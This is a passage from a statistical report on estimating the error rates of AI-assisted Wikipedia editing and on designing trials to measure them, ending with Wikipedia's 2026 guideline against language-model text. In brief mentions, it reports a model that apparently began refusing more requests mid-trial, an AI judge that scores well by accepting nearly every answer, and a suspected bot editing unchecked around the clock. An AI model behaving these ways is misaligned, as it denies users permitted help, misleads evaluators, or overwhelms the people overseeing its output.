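| Finding contradictions | GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.1 | 2024 to early 2025 |
| Finding factual errors | GPT-5 | October and November 2025 |
| Writing cited articles | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and others | December 2025 |
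| Editing documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4 and others | April 2026 |

None of these scores represents the models of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Nunziatini and Speroni don't name the language model in their translation study, but the prices they give date from November 2025, so it is probably out of date too. Newer models are likely to do better on most of these tasks, though the legal citation experiment shows that progress isn't always steady.

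Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so someone could easily update Bayer's experiment by giving a current model the same 31 articles as they stood in October and November 2025 and counting how many of the 38 confirmed errors it found. That would measure recall only for errors that GPT-5 found. The tester would also have to keep the model from looking up Bayer's published answers, and couldn't rule out that it had already seen them in training.

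## Can an error rate be recovered from records that were checked selectively?

An error rate can be recovered from selectively checked records if someone also has information about the unchecked ones. Checking a random sample of a few hundred of those can be enough. Without that information, the checked records usually narrow the error rate only to a wide range.

Suppose editors make 10,000 AI-assisted edits to Wikipedia. Volunteers flag 500 of them as probable AI text, check them all correctly and find that 300 are faulty. Nobody checks the other 9,500. The error rate among flagged edits is 60%, but a reader needs the rate for all 10,000.

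### Worst-case bounds

If none of the unchecked edits is faulty, the true rate is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%. If all of them are faulty, the rate is 9,800 out of 10,000, or 98%. The flagged edits are consistent with any rate in between. The range is 95 percentage points wide because 95% of the edits are unchecked, so rechecking the flagged edits would not narrow it.

Cochran used bounds like these in 1953 for surveys with missing data, but abandoned them because they were often so wide, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The economist Charles Manski later applied them to questions of cause and effect. He starts with the range that the data alone allow, then works out how far each added assumption narrows it.

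In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) applied this approach to Illinois, among other places. The state had tested only about 0.5% of its population by April 6, 2020, so the worst-case range for the share infected was more than 99 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, since most people needed symptoms or a known contact to get a test. This lowered the upper bound to 51.7%. The bound was still high because they allowed for up to 40% of negative results to be wrong.

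A similar assumption for Wikipedia would be that unflagged edits are faulty no more often than flagged ones. The range then becomes 3% to 60%, so the 60% that volunteers see is the upper limit rather than the best guess. The assumption is plausible, but it could be wrong if people who disguise their AI text are also the most careless about sources.

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) narrows the range further by limiting how selective the testing could have been. If the odds of a fault are between 5 and 50 times as high among flagged edits as among unflagged ones, the overall error rate is between about 6% and 25%. But the flagged edits provide no evidence for either the 5 or the 50, so both would have to be justified some other way. Manski and Molinari declined to add stronger assumptions for this reason, and urged random testing instead.

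### A random check of the unflagged edits

Now suppose that volunteers draw 400 of the 9,500 unflagged edits at random and find 20 faulty, or 5%. That implies about 475 faulty edits among all the unflagged ones. With the 300 already found, the total is 775, for an error rate of about 7.8%:

(500/10,000) × 60% + (9,500/10,000) × 5% = 7.75%

The flagged edits add no sampling error, because volunteers checked all of them. The standard error of the 5% rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying this by 0.95, the unflagged share of edits, and by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2 points. The rough 95% interval for the overall rate is 5.7% to 9.8%.

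The 60% that volunteers saw among flagged edits was almost eight times as high as the estimated overall rate.

The narrow interval depends on the random draw as well as the extra checking. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) distinguish what the checked cases prove from what random selection lets a researcher infer. Because 9,100 edits remain unchecked, the 900 checked edits prove only that the overall error rate is between 3.2% and 94.2%.

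This method is called *two-phase sampling*. Researchers first record something easy to observe about every case, such as whether it has a flag. They then do the more laborious check on a random sample from each group and weight the results by the groups' sizes. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which applies the method to records labeled by a language model, traces it to work by Neyman in 1934. It also shows that, if the number of human checks is fixed, labeling more records with the model eventually stops improving precision. In the Wikipedia example, 100,000 edits with the same proportions and the same 400 random checks would still give a margin of about 2 points. Halving the margin would take about 1,600 checks.

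The flags don't have to be accurate for this to work. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers to 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence. Many models were badly overconfident, but the groups were still useful because more confident answers tended to be right more often. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.5%. Estimating it from 200 checked answers gave a typical error of 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more checks. The error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number, because too many checks went to small groups that hardly affected the total.

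Using a second model to check the remaining edits may save less work than it seems, because people must still measure how often that model is wrong and correct for its errors, as they would for a detector's. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on the same exam. Under idealized assumptions, only 6 pairings needed fewer human checks than checking a random sample by hand. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human checks as the random sample. A judge that is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones can still score well by accepting nearly every answer from a model that is usually right.

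The Wikipedia example also assumes that someone has a list of all 10,000 edits. OKA has one for its translations, but nobody has one for Wikipedia as a whole. Anyone designing a new study first has to find a way to get such a list.

### Weighting by the chance of being checked

*Inverse-probability weighting* gives the same answer and also works for more complicated samples. It weights each checked case by 1 divided by its chance of being checked. Every flagged edit was checked, so each counts once. An unflagged edit had a 400 in 9,500 chance of being checked, so each one checked counts 23.75 times, to represent itself and similar edits that were not checked. The estimated number of faulty edits is 300 × 1 + 20 × 23.75, or 775.

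*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) describes a real audit of this kind, in which language models classified 26,279 passages from company filings and people checked 1,000 of them, including passages the models had not picked out. In an early pilot, people checked 120 of the 223 passages that the models had marked as positive, but only 59 of the 1,740 that had received no positive vote. To represent the whole pilot, each checked passage would need a weight of about 29 in the larger group and about 2 in the positive group. Counting checked passages equally would have made positives look far more common than they were.

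The researchers also used all 1,000 human judgments to improve the models' instructions, so testing the improved system on the same passages would tend to overstate its performance.

Weighting requires every case to have a known, nonzero chance of being checked. If volunteers never check edits that cite printed books, no weight can make the other edits represent them. Very small chances make the estimate unstable. If volunteers had checked only 40 unflagged edits and found 2 faulty, each checked edit would count as 237.5 edits. Finding one faulty edit instead of two would lower the estimated error rate from 7.8% to 5.4%.

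### The Begg-Greenes correction

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a test. Doctors often perform a biopsy or another definitive procedure mainly on patients whose first test was abnormal, so researchers know little about whether the other patients have the disease. This distortion is called *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of them.

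In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented study of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancer in whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction assumes that the biopsied patients in each row are typical of that row. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100 patients with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

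In the Wikipedia example, the same correction lowers the estimated share of faulty edits that flagging catches from 94% to 39%. Volunteers found 320 faulty edits, of which 300 had flags, but the corrected total is 775 faulty edits.

The correction works only if, among patients with the same scan result, the decision to do a biopsy is unrelated to whether the patient has cancer. Suppose that doctors biopsied 40 patients with normal scans because they had felt a lump, and that none of the other 360 had cancer. The table would look the same, but the scan would have missed 5 cancers instead of 50, and its true sensitivity would be 93%.

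Researchers can adjust for the lump or a doctor's hunch only if someone recorded it. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version of the correction for breast cancer tests that accounts for imaging and clinical information.

Even when its assumption holds, the correction can be unstable. Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if 2 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, but 87% if only 1 did. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case among the patients with a definitive result would have lowered it to 70%.

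### When nobody knows why a case was checked

Suppose that the 400 checked unflagged edits did not come from a random draw. Volunteers simply happened to check them over the course of a year, found 20 faulty and kept no record of why they had opened each one. The overall error rate then depends on something the log doesn't show:

| Volunteers' chance of opening a faulty unflagged edit | Faulty among all unflagged edits | Overall error rate |
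|---|---|---|
| Same as for a sound edit | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Twice as high | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Half as high | 9.5% | 12.0% |

Volunteers might open faulty edits more often because they look odd. They might instead open them less often, if they skip edits that cite hard-to-find books and those edits are faulty more often than average. An analyst who treated the 400 as a random sample would report 7.8% with a margin of error of 2 points in all three cases, and would be wrong in these two.

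Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that evaluating a medical prediction model only on patients with known outcomes can give a badly biased estimate of its performance on all patients. A small random sample drawn alongside the volunteers' log would show roughly how far off the log was.

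### Capture-recapture

A different method estimates how many errors two reviewers both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors in a set of AI-assisted articles and another, working separately, finds 50. Thirty errors are on both lists, so together they have found 80. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the total is 100. That leaves 20 errors that neither reviewer found.

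In general, if the reviewers find *a* and *b* errors and share *c*, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. In *Cardinalities in proofreading*, Klazar (2025) credits the mathematician George Pólya with giving proofreaders this solution in 1975. The idea is much older in biology, where it is known as *capture-recapture*. A biologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, and later counts how many of a second catch have marks. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised the method in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord, in Denmark.

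The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. Real errors aren't. Suppose the articles contain 50 blatant errors and 150 subtle ones:

| Errors | True total | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 50 |
| Subtle | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 150 |
| All | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

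The reviewers again find 60 and 50 errors, with 30 in common, but the true total is now 200. The overlap is large because both reviewers found most of the same blatant errors. Under the formula, an overlap that large implies that they found most of the errors of every kind, so the estimate is only half the true total.

Estimating each kind of error separately gives the right answer here, but the estimate for subtle errors depends on just two that both reviewers found. If they had both found only one, the estimate would have been 300, and if they had both found three, it would have been 100. Errors that neither reviewer could find, such as a false claim about a book that neither can obtain, wouldn't affect the estimate.

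Tests on documents with known errors confirm that the estimates tend to be too low. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used lists of defects that software professionals at NASA had found in eight requirements documents. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers combined the lists to simulate teams of different sizes and compared several estimation methods, including ones that allow for some defects being harder to find. The methods generally underestimated the total, and none was satisfactory for teams of fewer than four. With three inspectors, the method they recommended had a median error of −27%.

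*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) is closer to Wikipedia editing, because the inspectors read a document with spelling and grammar errors. Briand and colleagues report that the basic method underestimated the total number of errors there too. Separating the errors found by many inspectors from those found by few improved the estimate, but it was still too low. Separating out the errors found by only one inspector made it too high.

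Wikipedia's volunteers would probably have the same problem, since many of them look for the same signs of AI writing. If reviewers divide up the work, so that one reads online sources and the other reads books, they will find few of the same errors and the estimate will be too high. False alarms also raise it. If 10 of the 60 errors the first reviewer reports aren't real and the second reviewer doesn't report those 10, the correct counts are 50 for each reviewer and 30 found by both, and the estimated total falls from 100 to 83.

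In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show that this weakness is general. Models that fit the observed lists equally well can give arbitrarily different totals, such as the 100 and 200 here, because they rest on different assumptions about the cases on no list. Researchers can't test those assumptions with the data. The paper concludes that researchers who can't justify such an assumption for their data should not produce an estimate.

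The three records of fake citations in US court cases would have this problem. Someone could match the cases in Charlotin's database with those in Lexis and Westlaw to estimate how many all three had missed, but the estimate would be of little use for counting fake citations that nobody caught.

### A list that contains only errors

Suppose the volunteers had published their 300 faulty edits and kept no record of anything else. Weighting would fail because a sound edit had no chance of being on the list. The Begg-Greenes correction would have no checked unflagged edits to extrapolate from. Capture-recapture might suggest how many more faulty edits there were, but not how many sound ones. No formula can recover the error rate from such a list, because it contains no information about the edits left out.

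Checking even a few of the unflagged edits at random narrows the plausible range for the overall error rate a great deal. If volunteers know the total number of edits, check 40 unflagged ones at random and find 2 faulty, the range shrinks from 3–98% to about 4–19%. Narrowing it to 5.7–9.8% takes 400 random checks, fewer than the 500 they had already made on the flagged edits.

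## What must a sound study of AI-assisted editing measure?

A sound study would have editors do the same writing tasks with and without a language model, then count the errors in both sets of finished texts. It would also count the errors in the model's uncorrected drafts. No published study of Wikipedia editing appears to do all of this, though several do parts of it.

As an invented example, suppose researchers ask volunteers to write a history section, with about ten cited claims, for short Wikipedia articles about towns.

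### Choosing the task, the towns and the editors

The researchers should list every town article that lacks a history section and draw from that list at random. Editors who chose their own towns would probably pick well-documented ones, and the error rate for those might not hold for the rest. The results would apply only to adding history sections, so copyediting and translation would need separate trials.

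The choice of editors can also affect a study's results. Šakota, Brant and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App*, describe a pilot test of Descartes, an AI model that suggested short descriptions, such as "Territory of Canada", to tell readers what an article is about. Volunteers graded the suggestions that editors had accepted. The average grade was 3.6 out of 5 for editors with fewer than 50 edits and 4.4 for those with more. A trial that recruited only experienced editors could therefore overstate the quality of the AI-assisted text that beginners would produce.

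*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) estimates that comparing how much AI helps or harms each group takes about four times the sample needed to measure the overall effect.

The unit of error in this example is a cited claim. Checkers should record separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true, because a true claim can cite a source that doesn't support it. Before any editor starts, the researchers should publish these definitions and name the one result that will answer their main question. Otherwise they could count errors in several ways and report whichever count looked most striking.

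### Saving what editors throw away

The trial's software should save every reply as soon as the model produces it. Suppose 30% of drafts have a serious fault, and each editor asks for three drafts and picks a sound one whenever there is one. If the faults are independent, only 2.7% of the chosen drafts will be faulty (0.3³). A researcher who saw only the chosen drafts would think the model failed about a tenth as often as it did.

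In the Descartes pilot, editors accepted 38% of 3,810 suggestions, with or without changes, and graders rated only those. They gave 90% of them at least 3 out of 5. The share of all suggestions that deserved at least a 3 could therefore be anywhere from about 34%, if none of the ungraded ones did, to about 96%, if all of them did. Some of the 62% that editors didn't accept may have been good, because that figure includes suggestions they never looked at.

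Checkers also need to judge the raw draft and the finished text separately. Suppose the model's drafts contain 1,000 claims, 120 of them faulty. Editors fix 90 of these but introduce 10 errors of their own, so 40 remain. The error rate is 12% before human review and 4% after it. Readers of the finished articles need the 4% figure, while anyone deciding whether to allow unreviewed AI text needs the 12% figure. Comparing the two sets of checks also shows that the editors fixed 75% of the model's errors.

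The saved record should include the exact version of the model, the full prompt, and the tools and sources available to the model. Quaremba and colleagues, whose tests of AI detectors appeared earlier, show how much these details can matter. They had GPT-4o mini write paragraphs for English Wikipedia articles and used software to score how well the facts matched those in the human-written originals. Quaremba and colleagues report these average scores, on a scale where a higher number means a closer match:

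| What the model received | Factual consistency |
|---|---|
| Article and section titles | 0.06 |
| Titles and up to ten questions about the content | 0.25 |
| Titles, questions and web search results | 0.38 |

Part of the rise is simply due to the questions steering the model toward the same facts as the original. Even so, a study that reported a score for "GPT-4o mini" without giving the prompt would be almost impossible to interpret.

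### Giving people the same task

Some towns have poor sources, and human editors make mistakes with those too. Without a human-only arm (texts that people write without AI), the researchers couldn't tell how many errors the model caused. AI researchers often leave this comparison out. *HumanVQA* (2026) examines 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images and finds that 52 include no human baseline.

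A study can't measure how often people make mistakes if it treats their text as the correct answer. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compares AI summaries of 100 hospital visits with the doctors' original notes, which it takes as the truth. That is a reasonable way to find mistakes in the summaries, but any error in the doctors' notes counts as correct.

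Researchers should randomly assign which editors use AI for which towns. If editors decided for themselves, the careful ones might avoid AI or the busy ones might prefer it, and either pattern could look like an effect of the model. One good design would have each editor write about some towns with AI and others without it, in random order, with the same time limit and library access. The researchers could then compare each editor's work with and without AI.

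A study should keep editors in the AI arm even if they ignore the AI available to them. In the Descartes results, graders would have reverted 2.3% of the AI descriptions that editors accepted, compared with 15.0% of the descriptions people wrote when the app offered no suggestion. But editors probably accepted the best suggestions. When they had a suggestion but wrote their own description, graders would have reverted 5.7%. Weighting the two groups by the 38% and 62% above gives about 4.4% for everyone who had suggestions available, which is the fairer figure to compare with 15.0%.

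That is still a large difference in the model's favor, but the graders would have rewritten about 33% of the descriptions from people with suggestions available and 26% from those without. Šakota and colleagues don't say whether they assigned editors to the groups at random or whether graders knew which descriptions were AI-written. The average grades were nearly equal, at 4.1 for AI descriptions and 4.2 for human ones, which is hard to reconcile with such a large gap in reverts.

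People in the human-only arm may secretly use a chatbot. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. Their suggestions included lending participants restricted laptops and letting them admit after the trial, without penalty, that they had used AI, so that researchers could exclude their data. Excluding people can bias a comparison, so researchers should report the result with and without those participants.

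### Checking claims without knowing who wrote them

The editors will know whether they have AI, but the researchers can hide this from the checkers. This is called *blinding*, and it avoids the bias that may have affected Wiki Education's audit. The researchers should mix claims from both arms in random order and show each with its citation and only as much surrounding text as the checker needs, because a single sentence has fewer signs of AI writing than a whole article. Afterward, they can test the blinding by asking the checkers to guess which claims came from the AI arm. If the checkers do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

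The checkers must open the cited sources, including books, to catch claims that the sources don't support. At least two checkers should independently judge the same sample of claims, and the researchers should report how often the checkers agree.

A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two checkers each mark 5% of claims as faulty at random, without reading them. They will agree on 90.5% of claims (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

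kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the checkers agree on 97% of claims, kappa is (0.97 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.68. The 2026 guidelines advise setting a minimum level of agreement in advance and give 0.70 on a similar measure as an example, so even 97% might not be enough. Checkers who fall below the minimum can discuss practice claims and clarify the rules before they check the real ones.

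A language model could do some of this work. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, one scored AI-written and clinician-written summaries of newborns' hospital stays against the same medical records. People would still have to measure any AI judge's errors by checking a random sample of its verdicts from each arm of the study.

### Counting different kinds of error

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* shows how the result can depend on what checkers count. It compares ward records for poisoning patients that physicians and two language models wrote. The average numbers of errors per record were:

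| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Omission | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Fabrication | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Total | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |

GPT-5.1 made 67% more errors overall than the physicians, and omissions account for more than four-fifths of the gap. The fabrication rates did not differ significantly, so a study that counted only fabrications would have found the models about as good as the physicians.

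Checkers can't find omissions by reading only the claims in a text. Before anyone sees the history sections, someone would have to list the main facts that each town's section should cover. The omission rate would be the share of listed facts that are missing, so its denominator differs from that of the error rate for claims.

In a copyediting trial, checkers would also need to count both the errors that editing removes and the errors it introduces. Suppose a set of articles starts with 30 errors, and AI-assisted editing removes 12 and introduces 5. Comparing only the totals would show the improvement from 30 errors to 23, but not the five correct statements that editing made wrong.

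A wrong digit in a town's population is less serious than a false accusation against its mayor. Checkers could use three grades of severity, still without knowing which arm a claim came from:

1. Minor: the error wouldn't mislead a reader about anything important, such as a slightly misspelled street name.
2. Moderate: the text gives a wrong fact, such as the wrong year for the opening of a bridge.
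3. Severe: the error changes the main point or could harm a living person.

The results should give the number of errors in each grade. The emergency department study reports that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but an average can be low even when a few errors are dangerous.

The trial should record both the time editors spend writing and the time others spend reviewing their work. If AI saves a writer 30 minutes but takes reviewers an extra 40, the community loses 10 minutes. Something like this may have happened on Korean Wikipedia, where volunteers built an AI editing tool called WikiVault. Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* that articles eventually arrived faster than the community could review them. Editors organized extra reviews and later limited the tool's use.

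The number of corrections a text receives is a poor substitute for checking it. In *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), an experienced editor who used language models said their edits had improved because "fewer people have had to come behind me and clean up". The edits may have improved, but the remaining errors may also have become harder to notice. In an experiment reported in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited abstracts without knowing whether a person or AI had written them. Less experienced authors made fewer definitive edits to the AI text, apparently because they took its fluency for quality.

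### How many claims to check

To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the researchers need this many independent claims:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 claims.

Claims in the same article aren't independent, because the same person wrote them, often from the same sources. The *intra-article correlation*, *r*, measures how much they resemble each other. It is 0 if a faulty claim says nothing about the article's other claims, and 1 if every article is either entirely sound or entirely faulty. If checkers examine *m* claims per article, the sample has to grow by a factor called the *design effect*:

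design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten claims per article and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the researchers need about 6,750 claims, from 675 articles, for the same margin of error. If the correlation is 0.1, about 3,470 claims are enough. Nobody knows the correlation for AI-assisted history sections, so the researchers should estimate it in a small pilot.

Comparing two arms requires a different formula. Suppose the true error rate is 5% without AI and 8% with it. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*), using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They need this many independent claims in each arm:

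n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 1,055

Practical problems can raise that number a lot. Each row after the first changes one thing:

| Situation | Claims needed per arm |
|---|---|
| Independent claims, 5% against 8% | 1,055 |
| Ten claims per article, with a correlation of 0.3 | 3,900 |
| The stricter 0.5% significance threshold that the 2026 guidelines recommend | 1,790 |
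| AI use, against the rules, in a fifth of the human-only work | 1,720 |
| Checkers who wrongly fail 5% of sound claims in both arms | 1,910 |
| Severe errors only, 0.5% against 1% | 4,670 |

Secret AI use in the human-only arm makes the two arms more alike, raising that arm's fault rate from 5% to 5.6%. Overly strict checkers raise the apparent fault rates to 9.8% for human text and 12.6% for AI text, so AI text looks only 1.3 times as faulty as human text instead of 1.6 times. A larger sample makes the difference easier to detect but doesn't correct the ratio.

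These calculations treat different articles as independent, but each editor will write several of them. If only ten people wrote all the sections, even thousands of claims would be weak evidence about other editors. The researchers should recruit as many editors as they can and allow for differences between them in the analysis.

A small check that finds no errors doesn't prove there are none. If 1% of claims were faulty, a sample of 300 independent claims would still have about a 5% chance of containing no faulty ones (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding none in 300 is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 1%. If the 300 came from 30 articles with the same correlation of 0.3, they would carry about as much information as 81 independent claims, and the upper limit would be nearer 4%.

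### The studies that come closest

Of the 51 studies of automatically generated Wikipedia content in *Machines in the Margins*, 44 used automatic measures, such as how closely the wording matched a reference text, and only 4 asked Wikipedia editors to judge the results. Each of the following newer studies meets some of the requirements:

| Study | What it does well | Main gap for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
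| Šakota and colleagues | Tests AI suggestions with 375 Wikipedia editors and includes human-written descriptions | Nobody graded the suggestions that editors rejected |
| Song and colleagues | Identifies every published edit made with WikiVault | Doesn't measure accuracy |
| *Accepted with Minor Revisions* | Hides from authors whether a person or AI wrote the text | Measures editing, not errors |
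| *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* | Counts several kinds of error for physicians and two models | Covers medical records, not encyclopedia articles |

A Dutch hospital study has one of the best designs for comparing finished texts, though it isn't about encyclopedia articles either. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries, each pair containing one by a physician and one by a language model for the same patient. Eight clinicians rated the summaries without knowing which was which, and the study reports how well the raters agreed with each other. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete.

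The physicians' summaries and the AI summaries had the same median total score, 14 out of 15, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI ones. The total score alone would not have shown that difference. The study evaluates fully automated summaries, so it doesn't show how good they would be after a physician corrected them.

WikiVault is the best opportunity for a quick study of AI-assisted editing on Wikipedia. The tool tags every edit that people publish with it, so researchers can find the text without a detector. By February 2026, 55 editors had used it to create 7,607 pages, 11.1% of all new pages on Korean Wikipedia in that period. Song and colleagues matched 4,360 of the WikiVault articles with others from the same week on similar subjects, and compared their length, readership, later edits and removals.

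Researchers could draw a few hundred of those pairs at random and have Korean speakers check the claims against their sources. This would give an error rate for published WikiVault text and a rough human baseline. It wouldn't show which drafts the editors had discarded, and the comparison articles could contain AI text from other tools. The editors also chose to use WikiVault, and most were experienced, so the result might not hold for beginners. But the articles already exist, so the only major work would be checking them.

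### Cost, ethics and new models

A large trial can be expensive. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, published lessons from a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory biology tasks, some with AI and others with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A writing trial doesn't need a laboratory, so it should cost much less.

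Suppose a section takes two hours to write and a claim takes ten minutes to check, including a second checker's time. With ten claims per section, the comparison of 5% with 8% would need about 390 sections in each arm and 2,900 hours of work. The researchers could save time by checking a random selection of the claims in each section. The cheapest number to check is:

m = √[(time per article / time per claim) × (1 − r) / r]

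Here that is √(12 × 0.7/0.3), or about 5. The trial would then need about 460 sections in each arm but only 2,600 hours in total. Checking the model's raw drafts would add at most 390 hours, though claims the editors left unchanged need checking only once. At $30 an hour, the writing and checking would cost about $90,000, not counting the organizers' time. The two-phase sampling described earlier could reduce the checking further.

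*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) questions whether trials should aim for a single yes-or-no answer and argues for detailed measurements of how people use AI at each step of a task. The saved drafts and prompts would provide much of that detail. A small study could use them to discover how editors miss errors, but it couldn't reliably distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 8%.

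Testing on live Wikipedia articles raises ethical problems, because readers could see false claims and volunteers who never agreed to take part might have to fix them. English Wikipedia's guideline would also forbid most of the AI text. In June 2025, after volunteer editors objected, the Wikimedia Foundation paused a test that showed readers AI-written article summaries, according to The Desk's *Wikipedia pauses test of AI-generated article summaries* (2025).

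Live experiments are possible when the risk is low. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* describes one from early 2024 that randomly assigned half of users to see a notice asking them to add a reference when their edit seemed to need one. For AI text, it is safer to keep the sections off Wikipedia until the trial is over, then offer the community only those that pass the checks and comply with its rules. Participants should consent to having their work recorded, but knowing about the recording may make them check more carefully, so the trial could underestimate the error rate in everyday editing.

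Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. A model can also change during a trial while keeping the same name. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that what seemed to be the same model had begun refusing more requests. Researchers can reduce this problem by using a fixed version that the developer promises to keep available and by running both arms at the same time.

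When a new model appears, the researchers can give it the same towns, sources and prompts and have checkers judge the new drafts. They can reuse the human-only results, so updating the error rate for raw drafts would take about 390 hours of checking. They would have to keep the human-written sections and the lists of expected facts private, or a model with web search could copy the answers. To update the error rate for finished text, they would also need editors to review the new drafts, because a better model's errors may be fewer but harder to catch.

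## Can editors reasonably restrict AI text without knowing its error rate?

Editors can reasonably restrict AI text without knowing its error rate if their reason would hold at any plausible rate. A shortage of people to check the text can be such a reason. But if editors restrict the text because they believe it is usually wrong, their reason depends on the error rate. English Wikipedia's editors gave both kinds of reason for the guideline they adopted in March 2026.

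### The March 2026 guideline

On March 20, 2026, English Wikipedia's editors agreed to prohibit using language models to generate or rewrite article content. The vote was 40 to 2 according to Quartz, and 44 to 2 by other counts. An earlier guideline, from an October 2025 discussion, barred people only from using a model to create a new article from scratch, so it didn't cover AI paragraphs added to existing articles.

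The new rule, in Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and adopt some after review, "provided the LLM doesn't introduce content of its own". They may also use a model to help translate an article from another Wikipedia into English, if they know the source language well enough to check the result. In May, Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule with the same two exceptions, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

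In both permitted uses, the editor has an original text to compare with the model's version. Someone who checks a new AI-written paragraph has to start from the sources, which usually takes longer. Editors can therefore justify the exceptions as the uses that are quickest to check, without comparing the error rates of permitted and forbidden uses. The permitted uses aren't necessarily safe, and Wiki Education discourages its participants from both.

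### Which arguments depended on a rate

The guideline's stated reason is that AI text "often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies". "Often" is a vague claim about frequency, since one passage in five might count as often. Wiki Education's audit supports the claim for newcomers' AI text that a detector can recognize.

Verifiability, one of those core policies, provides an argument for restricting AI text that doesn't depend on knowing the error rate. Readers must be able to find each claim in a reliable source, and the person who adds a claim is responsible for showing that they can. An editor who pastes in unchecked text has ignored that responsibility, even if every claim turns out to be correct. But this argument applies only to unchecked AI text, and the guideline also forbids text that an editor has checked line by line.

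The work of checking AI text is a stronger argument for restricting it. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a comment that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports of problems with language models. In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, said that "an AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day" (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). If such an agent added one passage every two minutes and each took 40 minutes to check, volunteers would need 480 hours to check a day's output.

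This argument holds as long as the error rate is unknown or known to be substantial, so it doesn't need a precise figure. It would fail if volunteers knew that only one in 10,000 of the agent's passages was faulty, because they could then check a small sample and leave the rest alone.

Some editors supported the rule for reasons unrelated to errors. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it was important to Wikipedians "that our content be written by humans". That objection would apply even to a model that never made mistakes. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, liked the rule because it was simple and clear.

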